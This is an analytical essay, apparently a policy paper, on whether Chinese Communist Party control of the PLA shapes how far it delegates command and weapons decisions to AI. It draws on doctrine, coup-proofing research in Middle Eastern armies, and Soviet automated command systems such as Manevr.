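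The same distinction applies to lost communications. An army that expects jamming can trust the officer on the spot, trust the machine, or build links that are harder to cut. The PLA has put great effort into building such links. Kania describes an extensive underground network of fibre-optic cables, backed by satellites and short-wave radio, with more redundancy than the American and NATO systems the PLA learned from. This network is consistent with both explanations. A leadership that wanted to keep control of distant units would build it, but so would any army that expected to fight close to home, where it can bury cables. American forces in the western Pacific, by contrast, must communicate across an ocean.

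### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The most useful comparison would be between navies using the same kind of machine against the same threat. Warships in many navies have automatic modes for shooting down missiles, so the rules for switching on a Chinese ship's automatic mode would be better evidence of the Party's influence than the mode's existence, which shows little. If a Chinese captain needed his commissar's agreement and an American captain facing the same missiles needed nobody's, the speed of the missiles could not explain the difference.

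Party control might not explain the PLA's approach to autonomy either. Kania notes that the PLA lacks recent combat experience and a corps of military lawyers like the American one, and either gap could make it more cautious or more careless with autonomy. Policies also differ among allies that have no ruling party to protect. The Cove, an Australian army website, lists three formulations of human control among Australia's partners. A fairer test would add Vietnam, whose army also belongs to a Communist Party, and Japan, whose forces have no commissars and have never fought a war. If the Chinese and Vietnamese rules resembled each other and differed from the Japanese and American ones, Party control would be a much better explanation.

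Studying changes within the PLA would avoid some of these difficulties. If the navy began requiring a higher headquarters to approve the automatic mode soon after a purge, while its ships, software and likely enemy stayed the same, politics would be the obvious cause. If the navy relaxed the rule after the software passed a hard series of tests, that would point to military need.

Nouwens suggests using civilian AI in China as a rough measure of how soon the PLA could build AI-enabled command, which could also serve as another test. If Chinese ports and power companies let AI make complicated decisions alone while PLA headquarters still refused to, a shortage of talent or capable software would become a less convincing explanation for the refusal. It would still be a possible one, because software that can run a port might fail as a command brain, which an enemy would try to deceive.

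## Does military AI threaten the Party's command of the armed forces?

Even if military need decides how much most armies delegate to machines, the Party could forbid some delegation on principle. PLA officers learn that "the Party commands the gun", and a machine that gives orders might seem to break this rule however well it fights. But the men who made the rule were worried about soldiers and rivals, so it may not forbid such a machine.

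### From Gutian to the National Defense Law

In December 1929, Party delegates from the Red Army's Fourth Army met at Gutian, a village in the south-eastern province of Fujian. Many of their troops had come over from warlord armies, and some officers thought politics got in the way of fighting. The meeting's resolution, drafted by Mao, condemned this view as the "purely military viewpoint" and rejected the claim that an army that is good militarily will naturally be good politically.

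Mao gave the principle its famous wording in a November 1938 speech, published as *Problems of War and Strategy*. He said that the Party commands the gun and that the gun "must never be allowed to command the Party". In the same passage he told Communists to seek military power for the Party and never for themselves. He warned them against the example of Zhang Guotao, a rival who had led his own army away from the central leadership during the Long March. So the principle was aimed at ambitious leaders as well as apolitical soldiers.

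The Party constitution, last revised in October 2022 and published in English by the Communist Party of China (2023), commits the Party to "absolute leadership" over the PLA. Article 20 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) states that the armed forces "belong to the people". Under Article 21 they "shall be led by the Communist Party of China", and Party organisations inside them follow the Party's constitution. State law therefore leaves it to the Party's own rules to define how Party leadership works, and the phrase "absolute leadership" doesn't specify which decisions a Party body must make itself.

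According to JURIST's *China amended national defense law takes effect* (2021), the 2020 revision of the law also gave the CMC overall responsibility for defence activities that it had previously shared with the State Council, China's cabinet. Ben Lowsen (2021), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, observes that the army's subordination to the Party, the state and individual leaders has been tangled throughout the Party's history. He thinks the revision strengthened Xi's own position.

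### What the principle could require of a machine

These clauses do not specify whether a munition may choose its own target. At least three readings of the principle are possible, and each would permit very different kinds of machines.

On a case-by-case reading, a Party body must approve each use of force. Software may find the missile launcher, follow it and recommend a weapon, but it must then wait for approval. Defense One (2025) describes a video of a similar system, shown at the Zhuhai Air Show stand of Norinco, a Chinese state arms manufacturer. The system did almost everything autonomously except give the commands to fire. A sales video is weak evidence of doctrine, however, and the person who gives the command to fire may simply be the operator on duty rather than someone acting for a Party committee.

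Taken literally, this reading would also put machines under stricter control than the PLA's officers. A commander may use the emergency exception and report to the committee afterwards, and committees do not vote on each shell fired. The reading is more plausible for decisions the Party already reserves for its top leaders, such as starting a war. Chen writes that only the CMC has the authority to mobilise the PLA.

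Under a rules reading, a Party body must approve the limits within which others use force. This is closer to how the PLA treats its officers, and it would allow the circling munition to attack inside an approved area until nightfall. It would allow a system to direct units only to the extent that a committee could state the limits of the system's authority beforehand. An order such as "Hold this valley with these three battalions" sets some limits, but it leaves open nearly everything about how to fight the battle.

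Retraining a weapon's software can change what the weapon attacks, even if the committee's written orders stay the same. Suppose the committee approves strikes on launchers in January, and engineers retrain the program that recognises them in March. The munition may now attack vehicles it would previously have ignored. To keep control of the rules, the committee would also have to approve important updates, or trust a technical body to do so, which would make the Party depend on new agents, with the problems already described.

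Under an outcome reading, Party command requires only that the result serve the Party, so any decision could be delegated, even the running of a whole campaign, provided the machine does what the Party would have wanted. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, suggests how the PLA might try to ensure this. He infers from a 2020 Chinese strategy textbook that military AI would have to meet standards of political reliability, perhaps through ideological filters on its training data or outputs, and that in war it might weigh the regime's security alongside military efficiency. His short commentary presents these features as possibilities and does not show that any such system exists.

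The outcome reading is also hard to reconcile with the principle's history. Under that reading, a general who ignored his orders and won would satisfy the principle. But at Gutian the Party refused to accept military success as proof of political soundness, and Mao's sentence is about who commands, whatever the result.

| What the principle requires | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon | System that directs units |
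|---|---|---|---|
| Party approval of each use of force | Allowed | Not allowed to strike without approval | Could move units, but not order fire |
| Party approval of the rules | Allowed | Allowed within approved limits | Allowed only where limits can be stated in advance |
| An outcome that serves the Party | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The rules reading, combined with case-by-case approval for the gravest decisions, best fits the PLA's existing practice. If that is right, the principle of Party command gives the Party a reason to keep a machine from starting a war or running one on vague instructions, but no clear reason to keep it from firing weapons.

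Chen writes that the PLA's forward units, including drones and robotic dogs, are gaining more freedom to move and more power to fire, while humans still command at headquarters. His account also suggests that the PLA protects the authority to command more carefully than the decision to shoot.

### The commander in the simulation

Chen's account comes from his 2024 report on the "virtual commander", a system at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College that has supreme command in computer war games. He describes the system as confined to a laboratory and, alongside this, mentions the principle that the Party commands the gun. Others have since cited the story as evidence that the Party forbids machines to command.

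The paper behind it appears to be *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation* (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025). Jia Chenxing is the engineer Chen names as the team's leader. The paper's issue of *Command Control & Simulation* is dated February 2025, after Chen's report. According to the abstract, existing simulations of joint operations are difficult to run without people because they have no entity that can make a commander's decisions intelligently.

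Suppose each run of a war game occupies 20 officers for a day. Testing a plan 500 times would then take 10,000 officer-days, which planners would want to avoid. If a program played the commander, a computer could do the runs unattended.

Jia and colleagues therefore model how a human commander thinks and behaves. They draw on the theory of naturalistic decision-making, which describes how experienced people make decisions under pressure, often by recognising a situation that resembles one they know. According to Chen, the program reproduces commanders' personalities and even their flaws. This is useful if the program is standing in for a human commander, but it would be an odd aim if the designers wanted to replace one.

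The abstract does not mention the Party or give any political reason for confining the program to a simulator, and Chen quotes no researcher on that point. EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander* attributes the Party principle to the paper, but the abstract does not support this. The simplest explanation for the confinement is that the team built the program as part of a simulator. China may well forbid AI to lead its forces, as Chen writes, but he cites no regulation, and the virtual commander is poor evidence that one exists.

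Another PLA project has a similar division of labour. The South China Morning Post's *China’s military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* describes a paper that Sun Yifeng and colleagues at the PLA's Information Engineering University published in the same journal in December 2023. Their military AI exchanges prompts with commercial language models, without human involvement, about tasks such as combat simulations. The researchers write that the results "assist human decision-making".

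Simulations can influence command even when they are used only in the laboratory. If a theatre staff tests four plans against a virtual opponent and sends the Party committee the one that won most often, the simulation has already narrowed the committee's options. This satisfies even the case-by-case reading, because a Party body approves the plan, but the committee's control then depends on whether its members can question the simulation.

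### Human control of nuclear weapons

China has made a public commitment on the use of nuclear weapons, the decision that any leadership would most want to keep for itself. When Xi met President Joe Biden in Lima on 16 November 2024, the two leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

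The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It does not define control, and it covers the decision to use the weapons but not the information behind that decision. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles and software rates the attack 95 per cent certain to be real. A leader with ten minutes to respond makes the decision himself, as the statement requires, but has little information except the software's rating.

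*China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Chinese analysts worry AI could shorten the time for decisions and produce wrong assessments from thin or biased data, and that an enemy could contaminate its training data. They conclude that trust in AI remains fairly low and that humans should stay central to nuclear command. The reasons Yuan attributes to them are technical and strategic: errors that nobody can explain, miscalculation and unintended escalation. Yuan adds that public information about how far China has put AI into its nuclear forces is hard to find, so outsiders can't compare the commitment to human control with practice.

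Conventional weapons could also cause a nuclear crisis without breaching the statement. Yuan describes "entanglement", where nuclear and conventional forces share bases, command networks or missiles that can carry either type of warhead. If the launcher at the edge of the wood carries such a missile and a munition attacks it without human direction, the attack involves no decision to use nuclear weapons, but the enemy may think that someone is trying to destroy his nuclear force.

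China's position on military AI in general is no more exact. Its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which Yuan quotes, calls for humans to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions". China endorsed the call to action from the first REAIM international summit on military AI in 2023, but did not endorse the declarations that followed in 2024 and 2026. Yuan cites analysts who think China wants to keep its options open.

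All these statements identify the controller only as a human, so control by a mutinous general with the launch codes would qualify. PLA Daily specifies a commander, the Party constitution gives leadership to the Party, and the Chairman Responsibility System gives final authority to one man. In the nuclear case, the Party can assume that the human will be Xi, but at lower levels of command these formulas could give control to different people.

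### The Party and its chairman

Lowsen notes that Xi is also commander-in-chief of the CMC's joint operations command centre. Suppose the centre bypasses the brigade, as a theatre command might, and sends the order to hit the launcher straight to a battery, with a copy to the brigade's Party committee. The Party would still formally be in command, because the order came from its own military commission, but the brigade's committee would have had nothing to decide.

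The chairman gains most from such a system, because fewer people can delay or alter his orders. His personal staff, who decide which of several hundred drone videos he sees, also gain, as do the engineers who maintain the network. Brigade and theatre commanders lose discretion. The commissar loses the influence in battle that he has as secretary of the committee, though he may gain work if Beijing wants someone on the spot to report whether the machines' orders are being carried out. The Party's other leaders have had little say over operations, but they lose some protection, because an army that works through many committees is harder for one man to turn against them.

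If the strike hit a school, the chairman could hardly blame a brigade commander who took no part in it. He would also not hear the committee's objections, some of which might have been right.

The committees would keep much of their power, because it lies in control over promotions, money and training, which a battle-management system would not affect. But they would lose their part in wartime decisions, which would make them closer to personnel boards than to the collective leadership that the PLA's regulations describe.

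Official doctrine leaves little room for a conflict between the Party and its leader. The Party's 2021 resolution on its history states that the Party's leadership of the army had weakened for a time, which put the principle that the Party commands the gun at risk. It presents the chairman's overall responsibility as part of the remedy. This view has some merit, since Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou abused the authority that Hu Jintao left to them. But the resolution treats personal control as the remedy for weak Party control, whereas Mao warned in 1938 that personal military power was a danger to the Party.

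Even without AI, Xi's personal command of the military can continue when collective Party leadership does not. Jaehwan Lim points out that the CMC, with two members left, cannot function as a Party committee, yet the Chairman Responsibility System still gives Xi a legal channel for his orders. Networks and software could extend this arrangement to theatres and brigades, which until now have been too much for one man to oversee.

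Chinese writers seldom discuss military AI as a threat to the Party's command. The theorists Iida surveyed divide authority between humans and machines, and Jia and colleagues model a single commander with no committee. Mayer finds that the 2020 textbook presents AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, and he expects it to tighten Party control by letting senior leaders follow operations in detail. He equates the Party with its senior leaders, which is also the official view.

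Commissars may have noticed that a data link could make Party committees redundant, even though they have not said so in print. An article making that argument would imply that the chairman was gaining power at the Party's expense, and few editors would risk publishing it. A worried commissar could more safely write in praise of collective leadership by Party committees, which is also official policy, and recommend that every new command system leave the committee time to meet.

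## What research on coup-proofing says about distrust and military effectiveness

Coup-proofing is the set of measures a ruler takes to make it harder for the armed forces to overthrow him. Political scientists have studied how it affects an army's fighting power, often in the Middle East, and their findings matter to both forecasts about the PLA. If distrust makes armies fight badly, a distrustful leadership has a strong motive to buy machines to compensate. But distrust may also take away what an army needs to use those machines.

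### Why a ruler might prefer a weaker army

A ruler who fears a coup gives sensitive commands to relatives and clients, and sets up a guard or militia strong enough to fight the regular army. He may restrict large exercises, because a brigade practising the capture of an airfield looks much like one starting a coup. He makes decisions himself and has units report upwards without talking to one another, which makes it hard for plotters to combine. All of these measures make the army less effective in war. A RAND report on the Chinese military (2025) includes promotion by loyalty and fragmented command among the measures that insecure leaders may choose even if doing so weakens their forces against a foreign enemy.

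These methods respond to what political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Mature democracies ease the problem through professional norms, legislative oversight, the rule of law and a free press (NDU Press 2019). Dictators have few of these. According to the older theories, dictators put coup-proofing first unless they expect a serious challenge from outside the regime, in which case they put competence first.

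Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that soldiers can also be disloyal without seizing power, by not defending the ruler against an uprising or rebellion. A competent army has less reason to save him because it often survives a change of regime intact.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weak but devoted army always fights for the ruler and defeats an uprising half the time. A better army would win 90 per cent of the time if it fought, but there is only an even chance that it would. It would therefore save him 45 per cent of the time, so he is safer with the weak army even if neither would ever attempt a coup. If the rebels would destroy the officers along with the ruler, the better army has a strong reason to fight and he should prefer it. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only in the narrow circumstances where a radical movement threatens the whole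 elite.

China saw this kind of refusal in 1989, when Xu Qinxian, who commanded the PLA's 38th Group Army, declined to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters. He made no attempt to take power, and a court martial later sent him to prison. Paine's argument supports the substitution view better than the fear of coups does, because a machine has no future under the next government to consider. Roff and Forethought make a similar point about rulers in general. However, the people who operate the machine do have such a future to consider.

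In the model in *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015), officers who overthrow the government must then defeat the state's opponent themselves, so a stronger opponent makes them more loyal. A general who removed Xi during a war over Taiwan, for example, would have to fight that war himself. A leadership that expected such a war could therefore appoint able officers with less fear of a coup, and would have less need to replace them with machines. The rulers Paine describes worry about crowds and rebels at home, while China's leaders have to consider both domestic threats and foreign enemies.

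### Guards and armies in the Middle East

Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, asked how the regimes of Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia had survived so long. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power in Syria, and Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq in 1979. Both were still in office when Quinlivan wrote.

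He found that all three regimes relied on people with special ties to the ruler, kept armed forces parallel to the regular army, and had several security agencies watch the army and each other. In 1973, Iraq's regime had learned the danger of relying on one agency when the Baath Party's security chief nearly carried out a coup.

Trusted people are scarce in such regimes. Asad's religious minority, the Alawites, made up 12 per cent of Syrians, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 per cent of the population, which implies fewer than 14 Alawite men of that age for every 1,000 Syrians. Quinlivan estimates that keeping order takes about 2 people per 1,000 in a peaceful country and as many as 20 in an internal conflict, so even if all of those men joined the security forces, there could be too few. Such a regime has an obvious use for weapons that let one trusted man do the work of ten. China's Communist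 Party recruits officers from a far larger population and makes them members, so its problem is knowing which of them to trust.

Coup-proofing did little harm to individual units in these armies, but it made it harder for a whole army to fight together. Guard units had better weapons, higher pay and more time to train, and some were quite effective by themselves. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred new T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to new brigades that crossed the Suez Canal and led the attack. Syria gave its tanks to Asad's guard and to two divisions that it held back, so the divisions that made the first assault had no T-62s. On the third day, two guard battalions attacked by themselves and seem to have lost much of the guard's T-62 force. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait that year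 without his knowledge.

By the same logic, a distrustful leadership may give its best machines to the headquarters it trusts most, regardless of where the fighting is. An assessment of China's drone force would therefore need to cover who controls the drones as well as how many there are.

Quinlivan disagrees with one item on the usual list of coup-proofing methods, keeping regular officers ignorant. The three regimes ran academies and staff colleges and encouraged technical skill, while trying to break up the officers' loyalty to one another. A skilled officer can work out how many units he would need to defeat the guard, but he still has to recruit people, and any of them may give him away. If each conspirator has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the plot, the chance of discovery is 40 per cent with ten conspirators and 87 per cent with forty. So a ruler can teach officers to use complicated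 machines without putting himself in more danger, unless the machines reduce the number of people needed for a coup.

A parallel force can also threaten the ruler. Asad's brother Rifaat commanded one, the Defense Companies, and in 1984 he used it to challenge Asad for power in Damascus. Asad faced him down, sent him abroad and cut the force to a single ordinary division. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that such measures give a ruler more time but leave the general risk of a coup high. A robotic guard would also need a commander, who might use it to seek power himself.

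### Armies that changed their practices

Quinlivan studied only coup-proofed regimes, so his study can't show how similar armies fight without coup-proofing. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) addresses this by comparing North Vietnam's army with South Vietnam's, and Iraq's with Iran's during their war of 1980 to 1988. She examines four practices: how each army promoted officers, how it trained, who could make decisions and how freely information moved. She then assesses how well each army's units handled their weapons and whether they could manage complex operations, which require different combat arms to coordinate and junior officers to adapt.

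The most useful comparison is between Iraq early and late in the Iran-Iraq War. At first Saddam promoted officers largely for loyalty and kept tight control of their decisions. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he gave his generals more freedom and had the expanded Republican Guard rehearse large attacks. Iraq retook Faw in 1988, and Quinlivan notes that the guard and the regular army fought together in the last big offensives. The regime and the population had not changed, so dictatorship alone can't explain the earlier failures. But Iraq also used poison gas heavily in 1988, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new practices.

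This suggests that a ruler can loosen his control over the military when he fears defeat more than he fears his officers. Xi could do the same without delegating decisions to machines. But Saddam did so only after more than five years of war, and a war over Taiwan might not last that long.

Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, looked for the same pattern across many wars. They expected coup-proofing to damage soldiers' leadership, initiative and ability to coordinate units, so that the side with more of it would do worse in battle. To measure it, they calculated the effective number of a country's rival ground forces:

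N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one force's share of all the troops. A country with a single army scores 1, and one with two equal forces scores 2. If a guard has 10 per cent of the troops and the army has the rest, the score is 1 / (0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2.

Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, cites their study as evidence that rival forces reduce effectiveness in combat. He attributes this to the forces taking resources from the regular army and making it harder for the parts of the military to work together. The effect also seems to vary within a country. *Capital gains* (2026) argues that rival forces change how much an army's performance depends on its distance from the capital.

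The statistical evidence has limits. Wars between states are rare, and several of those between 1967 and 1999 set Israel against the same neighbours, so the sample is small and its cases are not fully independent. Poor and unstable countries may also have both more coup-proofing and worse armies for other reasons. Talmadge's comparison of one army at two dates is less vulnerable to that problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

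### Air defence in Iraq and North Vietnam

The research described so far does not show whether better technology could make up for distrust. *Technology, Civil-Military Relations, and Warfare in the Developing World* (Biddle and Zirkle, 1996) offers the closest historical test, comparing how Iraq and North Vietnam used complex air defences against American air power.

In an air-defence network, a radar crew reports an aircraft to a control centre, which compares the report with others, decides whether the aircraft is hostile and assigns it to a missile battery. The battery's commander then has to judge when to switch on his own radar, which he needs to guide a missile but which also shows the enemy where he is. The network fails if crews report what their superiors want to hear, or if the battery commander waits for permission.

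Iraq went to war in 1991 with a modern computerised air defence network built by a French company, but the American-led coalition broke it up within days. North Vietnam had older Soviet missiles, guns and fighters, but its crews learned to use them well and were still defending Hanoi and Haiphong fiercely during the American bombing of December 1972. Biddle and Zirkle argue that relations between political leaders and officers help explain the difference. Saddam's distrust of his officers left Iraq's military unable to make full use of the equipment he had bought.

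Iraq's poor performance suggests that technology can't free a ruler from the trade-off. According to a separate RAND study for the US Army, many developing countries can't improve their forces just by buying hardware, because their command structures are inflexible or their doctrine and training are poor.

However, the better performer in this comparison also had a Communist Party army with political officers. *Vietnamese Defense against Aerial Attack* reports that the Vietnamese revolutionaries insisted on tying the military side of the war to the political side and, if anything, put the political side first. So the comparison is evidence against distrust of officers, but not against Party control. Of the two cases, Saddam's military is the less similar to the PLA, so its failures are a weaker basis for conclusions about the PLA.

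Two cases can't settle the question. The coalition of 1991 had stealth aircraft and much better anti-radar weapons than the Americans had over Hanoi. North Vietnam had years to learn, while Iraq had days, and it also had help from Soviet advisers and Chinese anti-aircraft troops. Iraq's computers passed information between people, so every link depended on somebody doing his job. A weapon that finds, identifies and attacks a target by itself has fewer such links, so Iraq's failure is weaker evidence about that kind of weapon.

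### What automation needs from the army around it

Some technology does seem to help distrustful rulers. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, leaders who have coup-proofed their armies and face an external threat try to offset the resulting weakness by seeking chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or by finding allies. The study also argues that coup-proofing lowers the return on ordinary military spending, which would make these alternatives more attractive. A few trusted men can guard a nuclear missile, and the missile can deter an enemy even if the country's military units have never learned to work together.

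Military AI could resemble either the missile or the air-defence network. The munition that hunts for a launcher within an approved area is closer to the missile, because once launched it needs no cooperation from the neighbouring brigade. A system that directs units is like the network on a much larger scale, because it needs accurate reports from every unit and people who will act promptly on its orders. Decision-support software falls somewhere between, depending on how much of its information comes from sensors and how much from officers.

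Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* explains why the difference matters. Lindsay treats AI as a cheaper way to make predictions. When a product becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as when cheap bread raises the demand for butter. Cheaper prediction likewise makes data more valuable, along with judgement about what to predict and what to do with the answer. AI has worked best where companies could supply both, usually for narrow problems with many past examples. A ride-hailing company can automate its routes and bills because it has maps, records of earlier trips and a clear idea of a good result, but it still needs a driver to cope with a crowded street.

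An army has few examples to learn from, since wars are rare and the enemy tries to make the next one different. It also has to decide what it wants, and Lindsay notes that choosing the right action is harder when an institution is politically divided. He expects armies that adopt AI to also adopt more standardised procedures.

Distrust damages both data and judgement. Officers who fear punishment send false reports to their superiors, as Lim argues about the purges. They also become reluctant to say what a good result would be, in case the leadership later disagrees. If engineers ask a brigade whether its planning software should value speed above saving ammunition, a frightened commander asks what the theatre command prefers instead of answering from experience. The engineers then build the system around a guess at what the commander's superiors would like.

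The standardised procedures might suit the PLA better. An army that already writes detailed regulations, limits its officers' discretion and wants everyone to report in the same form has partly prepared its decisions for a machine. This advantage disappears if the reports are consistent in form but false. Still, an army whose officers speak freely may not always automate faster.

In 2023, Lindsay could still describe war at machine speed as always ten years away. General-purpose models have since learned many tasks without large sets of specialised examples, so the shortage of wartime data may be a smaller obstacle than he thought. Better models can also detect contradictions between reports. But they still can't determine how many of a brigade's launch vehicles will start if nobody has checked them and the only record is falsified.

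### How closely the PLA resembles these armies

The PLA has never staged a successful coup. The closest it came was an alleged plot in 1971 around Lin Biao, Mao's defence minister and chosen successor, who died in a plane crash while fleeing. The PLA's Party committees date from the revolution, so they were not created to protect Xi from a coup. Most of the armies in the coup-proofing studies served personal or military dictators, several of whom had taken power in coups.

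| Method | Iraq and Syria | The PLA |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | Relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the ruler's sect | Political vetting of all officers, and some favour for those with ties to leaders |
| Rival forces | Large guards with the best weapons | The People's Armed Police, smaller and mainly for unrest |
| Restricted training | Varied by regime and date | Large exercises, though political study takes up time |
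| Central command | The ruler in person | The chairman at the top, committees below |
| Divided information | Several competing security agencies | Commissars who report on commanders separately |

The formula Pilster and Böhmelt use would miss most of what is distinctive about China. With two million troops in the PLA and roughly half a million in the People's Armed Police, the formula gives a value of about 1.5, which would not change if the Party abolished every commissar. Their results therefore provide little evidence on whether committees and commissars make an army fight worse.

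Evidence from China itself is better on appointments. Mattingly (2022), in *How the Party Commands the Gun*, collected more than 10,000 PLA appointments and found that leaders generally try to balance loyalty with professionalism. They favour officers with factional ties to them when they face domestic threats, and experienced officers when they face foreign ones. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reran the analysis on his data and reproduced all the main results. This confirms the calculations, but personal ties and combat experience are still imperfect measures of loyalty and competence.

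These findings make the PLA look more flexible than Syria's army under Asad. They also mean that either domestic unrest or a foreign threat could increase the demand for machines. Unrest would fill the senior ranks with loyal officers of uncertain skill, who would need advice that machines could give. A foreign threat would bring in more capable officers whom the leader knows less well, and he might want machines that let him act without them.

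Factions have also weakened. The Wilson Center's *The Decline of Factions in the PLA*, based on over 12,000 appointments, reports that a career tie to a general on the CMC strongly predicted promotion under Hu Jintao but mattered far less under Xi. This could mean that officers now rise more on merit, or equally that Xi has taken control of promotions from the generals, which would bring China closer to the personal regimes in the coup-proofing studies.

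Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* offers a reason why China avoided coups without copying Iraq. They argue that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last because rebel leaders had to give their commanders real authority to win, and the two sides trust each other enough to keep sharing power afterwards. Their statistics cover Africa, where 78 per cent of such regimes since independence were still in power, but the description fits the Chinese Communist Party, which fought for two decades before it took Beijing. If this explanation holds for China, the generals stayed loyal partly because they shared power.

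Nobody who fought in that war is still in command, and Xi has left most of the CMC's seats empty. Lim (2024) sees growing personal control over the military under Xi and expects it to affect both combat readiness and elite politics. If he is right, the older PLA is a poor match for the regimes Quinlivan described, and the present one is a somewhat better match. The present PLA would also have more reason than before to want weapons that need few trusted people.

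## How the Soviet military automated command under Party control

The Soviet Union is the closest precedent for the PLA's position because a Communist Party also ran its army from within. Iraq and Syria had distrustful rulers, but their armies weren't run this way. Soviet officers were testing computers in command by 1961. The Soviet case doesn't fit either forecast neatly, because the Party did little to keep machines out of command, yet they arrived late and in small numbers.

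### One commander with a political deputy

The Red Army began with commissars who countersigned commanders' orders. In the 1920s the Party moved towards one-man command (единоначалие), under which a single officer decides and answers for the result. It brought commissars back in 1937, during Stalin's purge of the officer corps, dropped them in 1940, and restored them after the German invasion of 1941. It abolished them for good on 9 October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad.

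The political officer then became the commander's deputy. He still ran political education and reported through his own chain, but the commander no longer needed his signature. Some collective discussion survived in armies and fronts (groups of armies), which had military councils with a political member. Within a division, the Party could still observe the commander but could no longer veto his decisions, whereas the PLA's dual command lets the Party both observe and veto.

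This matters for a command computer because it turns somebody's choice into orders. That choice was plainly the commander's in a Soviet division, but in a PLA division it may be the commander's or the Party committee's, depending on the decision.

### Kitov and the shared network

Anatoly Kitov was an army engineer and deputy scientific director of the Defence Ministry's Computer Centre No. 1. He was also an early Soviet defender of cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and organisations use information to control what they do. The Soviet press attacked cybernetics in the early 1950s as an American pseudoscience. In 1955 Kitov and the mathematicians Sergei Sobolev and Aleksei Lyapunov defended it in a leading philosophy journal, and official opinion soon turned in its favour. The historian Slava Gerovitch says in a talk that a group of scientists published a collection called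 "Cybernetics in the Service of Communism" just in time for the Party congress of October 1961 (Gerovitch, in *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*).

Kitov was punished between these two dates, but the details suggest that he was not a victim of the old hostility to cybernetics. He wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, twice in 1959. The first letter, which the Russian Virtual Computer Museum dates to January, proposed running the economy with computers instead of by hand. The second, in the autumn, came with a plan called the "Red Book" for one network of computer centres to serve both the civilian administration and the army. Plekhanov Russian University of Economics' *Kitov from cybernetics to digital economics* (2020) treats this shared network as central to his work. The second letter also accused several leaders, above all those of the Defence Ministry, of being slow to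 adopt computers.

The authorities rejected the plan, expelled Kitov from the Party and removed him from his post. The army soon dismissed him. *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov*, a colleague's memoir from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, dates the expulsion to around mid-June 1960.

He had gone over his superiors' heads to tell the Party leader that they were failing, and he wanted them to share the army's computers with civilians. Either would have been enough to anger even a ministry that had no objection to computers. His later career also suggests that a ministry could accept his ideas when it owned the machines. He became chief designer of a computerised management system for the Ministry of Radio Industry, and the system served as a model for nine defence industry ministries.

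Other scientists kept proposing national networks until 1989, but none succeeded. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces the proposals of the 1960s and 1970s through the Party and government agencies that debated and revised them. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters) attributes the failure to competition between self-interested institutions, and contrasts this with the well-managed state funding behind the internet's American predecessor. Both accounts describe the Party more as a place where ministries defended their authority than as a unified opponent of computers.

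### Manevr, from report to order

Inside the army the case for automation was nuclear. Missiles and fast-moving troops left staffs too little time to collect reports and write orders by hand, as one Soviet article translated by the CIA (1976) argued in calling for automated systems at every level of command. Bogorodskiy and Khabarov (1978), in *The Use of New Technical Means in Troop Control*, describe several large experimental exercises in 1961 and 1962 that tested such equipment in the field. (The dates of these articles are misleading. The CIA translated them in the 1970s from a secret edition of the journal *Military Thought*, which reportedly closed at the end of 1970.)

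In May 1964 the Party's Central Committee and the Council of Ministers ordered an automated command system for a whole front. The resulting system, Manevr ("Manoeuvre"), was designed mainly in Minsk. According to Military Review's *Maneuver*, an unsigned and admiring history, Manevr linked the front to its armies, their divisions and the regiments below them. A division and its regiments had 26 vehicles fitted with computers, screens and radios, and the higher levels had about 100.

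Suppose a Soviet reconnaissance patrol finds an enemy missile launcher at the edge of a wood. An operator enters the type of target, its position and the time as a codogram, a message in a fixed format that a computer can read. The regiment's vehicle passes it to the division, where the computer adds it to a shared database and the launcher appears on the staff's displays. Software can then calculate, for example, which batteries are in range and how soon each could fire, work that used to occupy several officers with maps and slide rules.

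The division commander picks a battery. His staff enters the decision as another codogram, and the battery's regiment receives it as an order. Manevr carries information up the chain of command and orders down it, and does calculations in between. Nobody delegates the choice of target to it, so today it would be called a decision-support system joined to a communications network.

Its designers wanted to cut this cycle to a tenth or less of the time it took by hand. A committee meeting within the cycle would reduce that gain. If the manual process takes 60 minutes, automation cuts it to 6, which is ten times as fast. If the cycle also includes a 20-minute meeting, the total falls from 80 minutes to 26, which is only about three times as fast, and the meeting's share of the total rises from a quarter to more than three quarters. A Soviet commander could avoid this delay, but for a PLA commander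 who had to consult his committee, better computers would make the committee the main source of delay.

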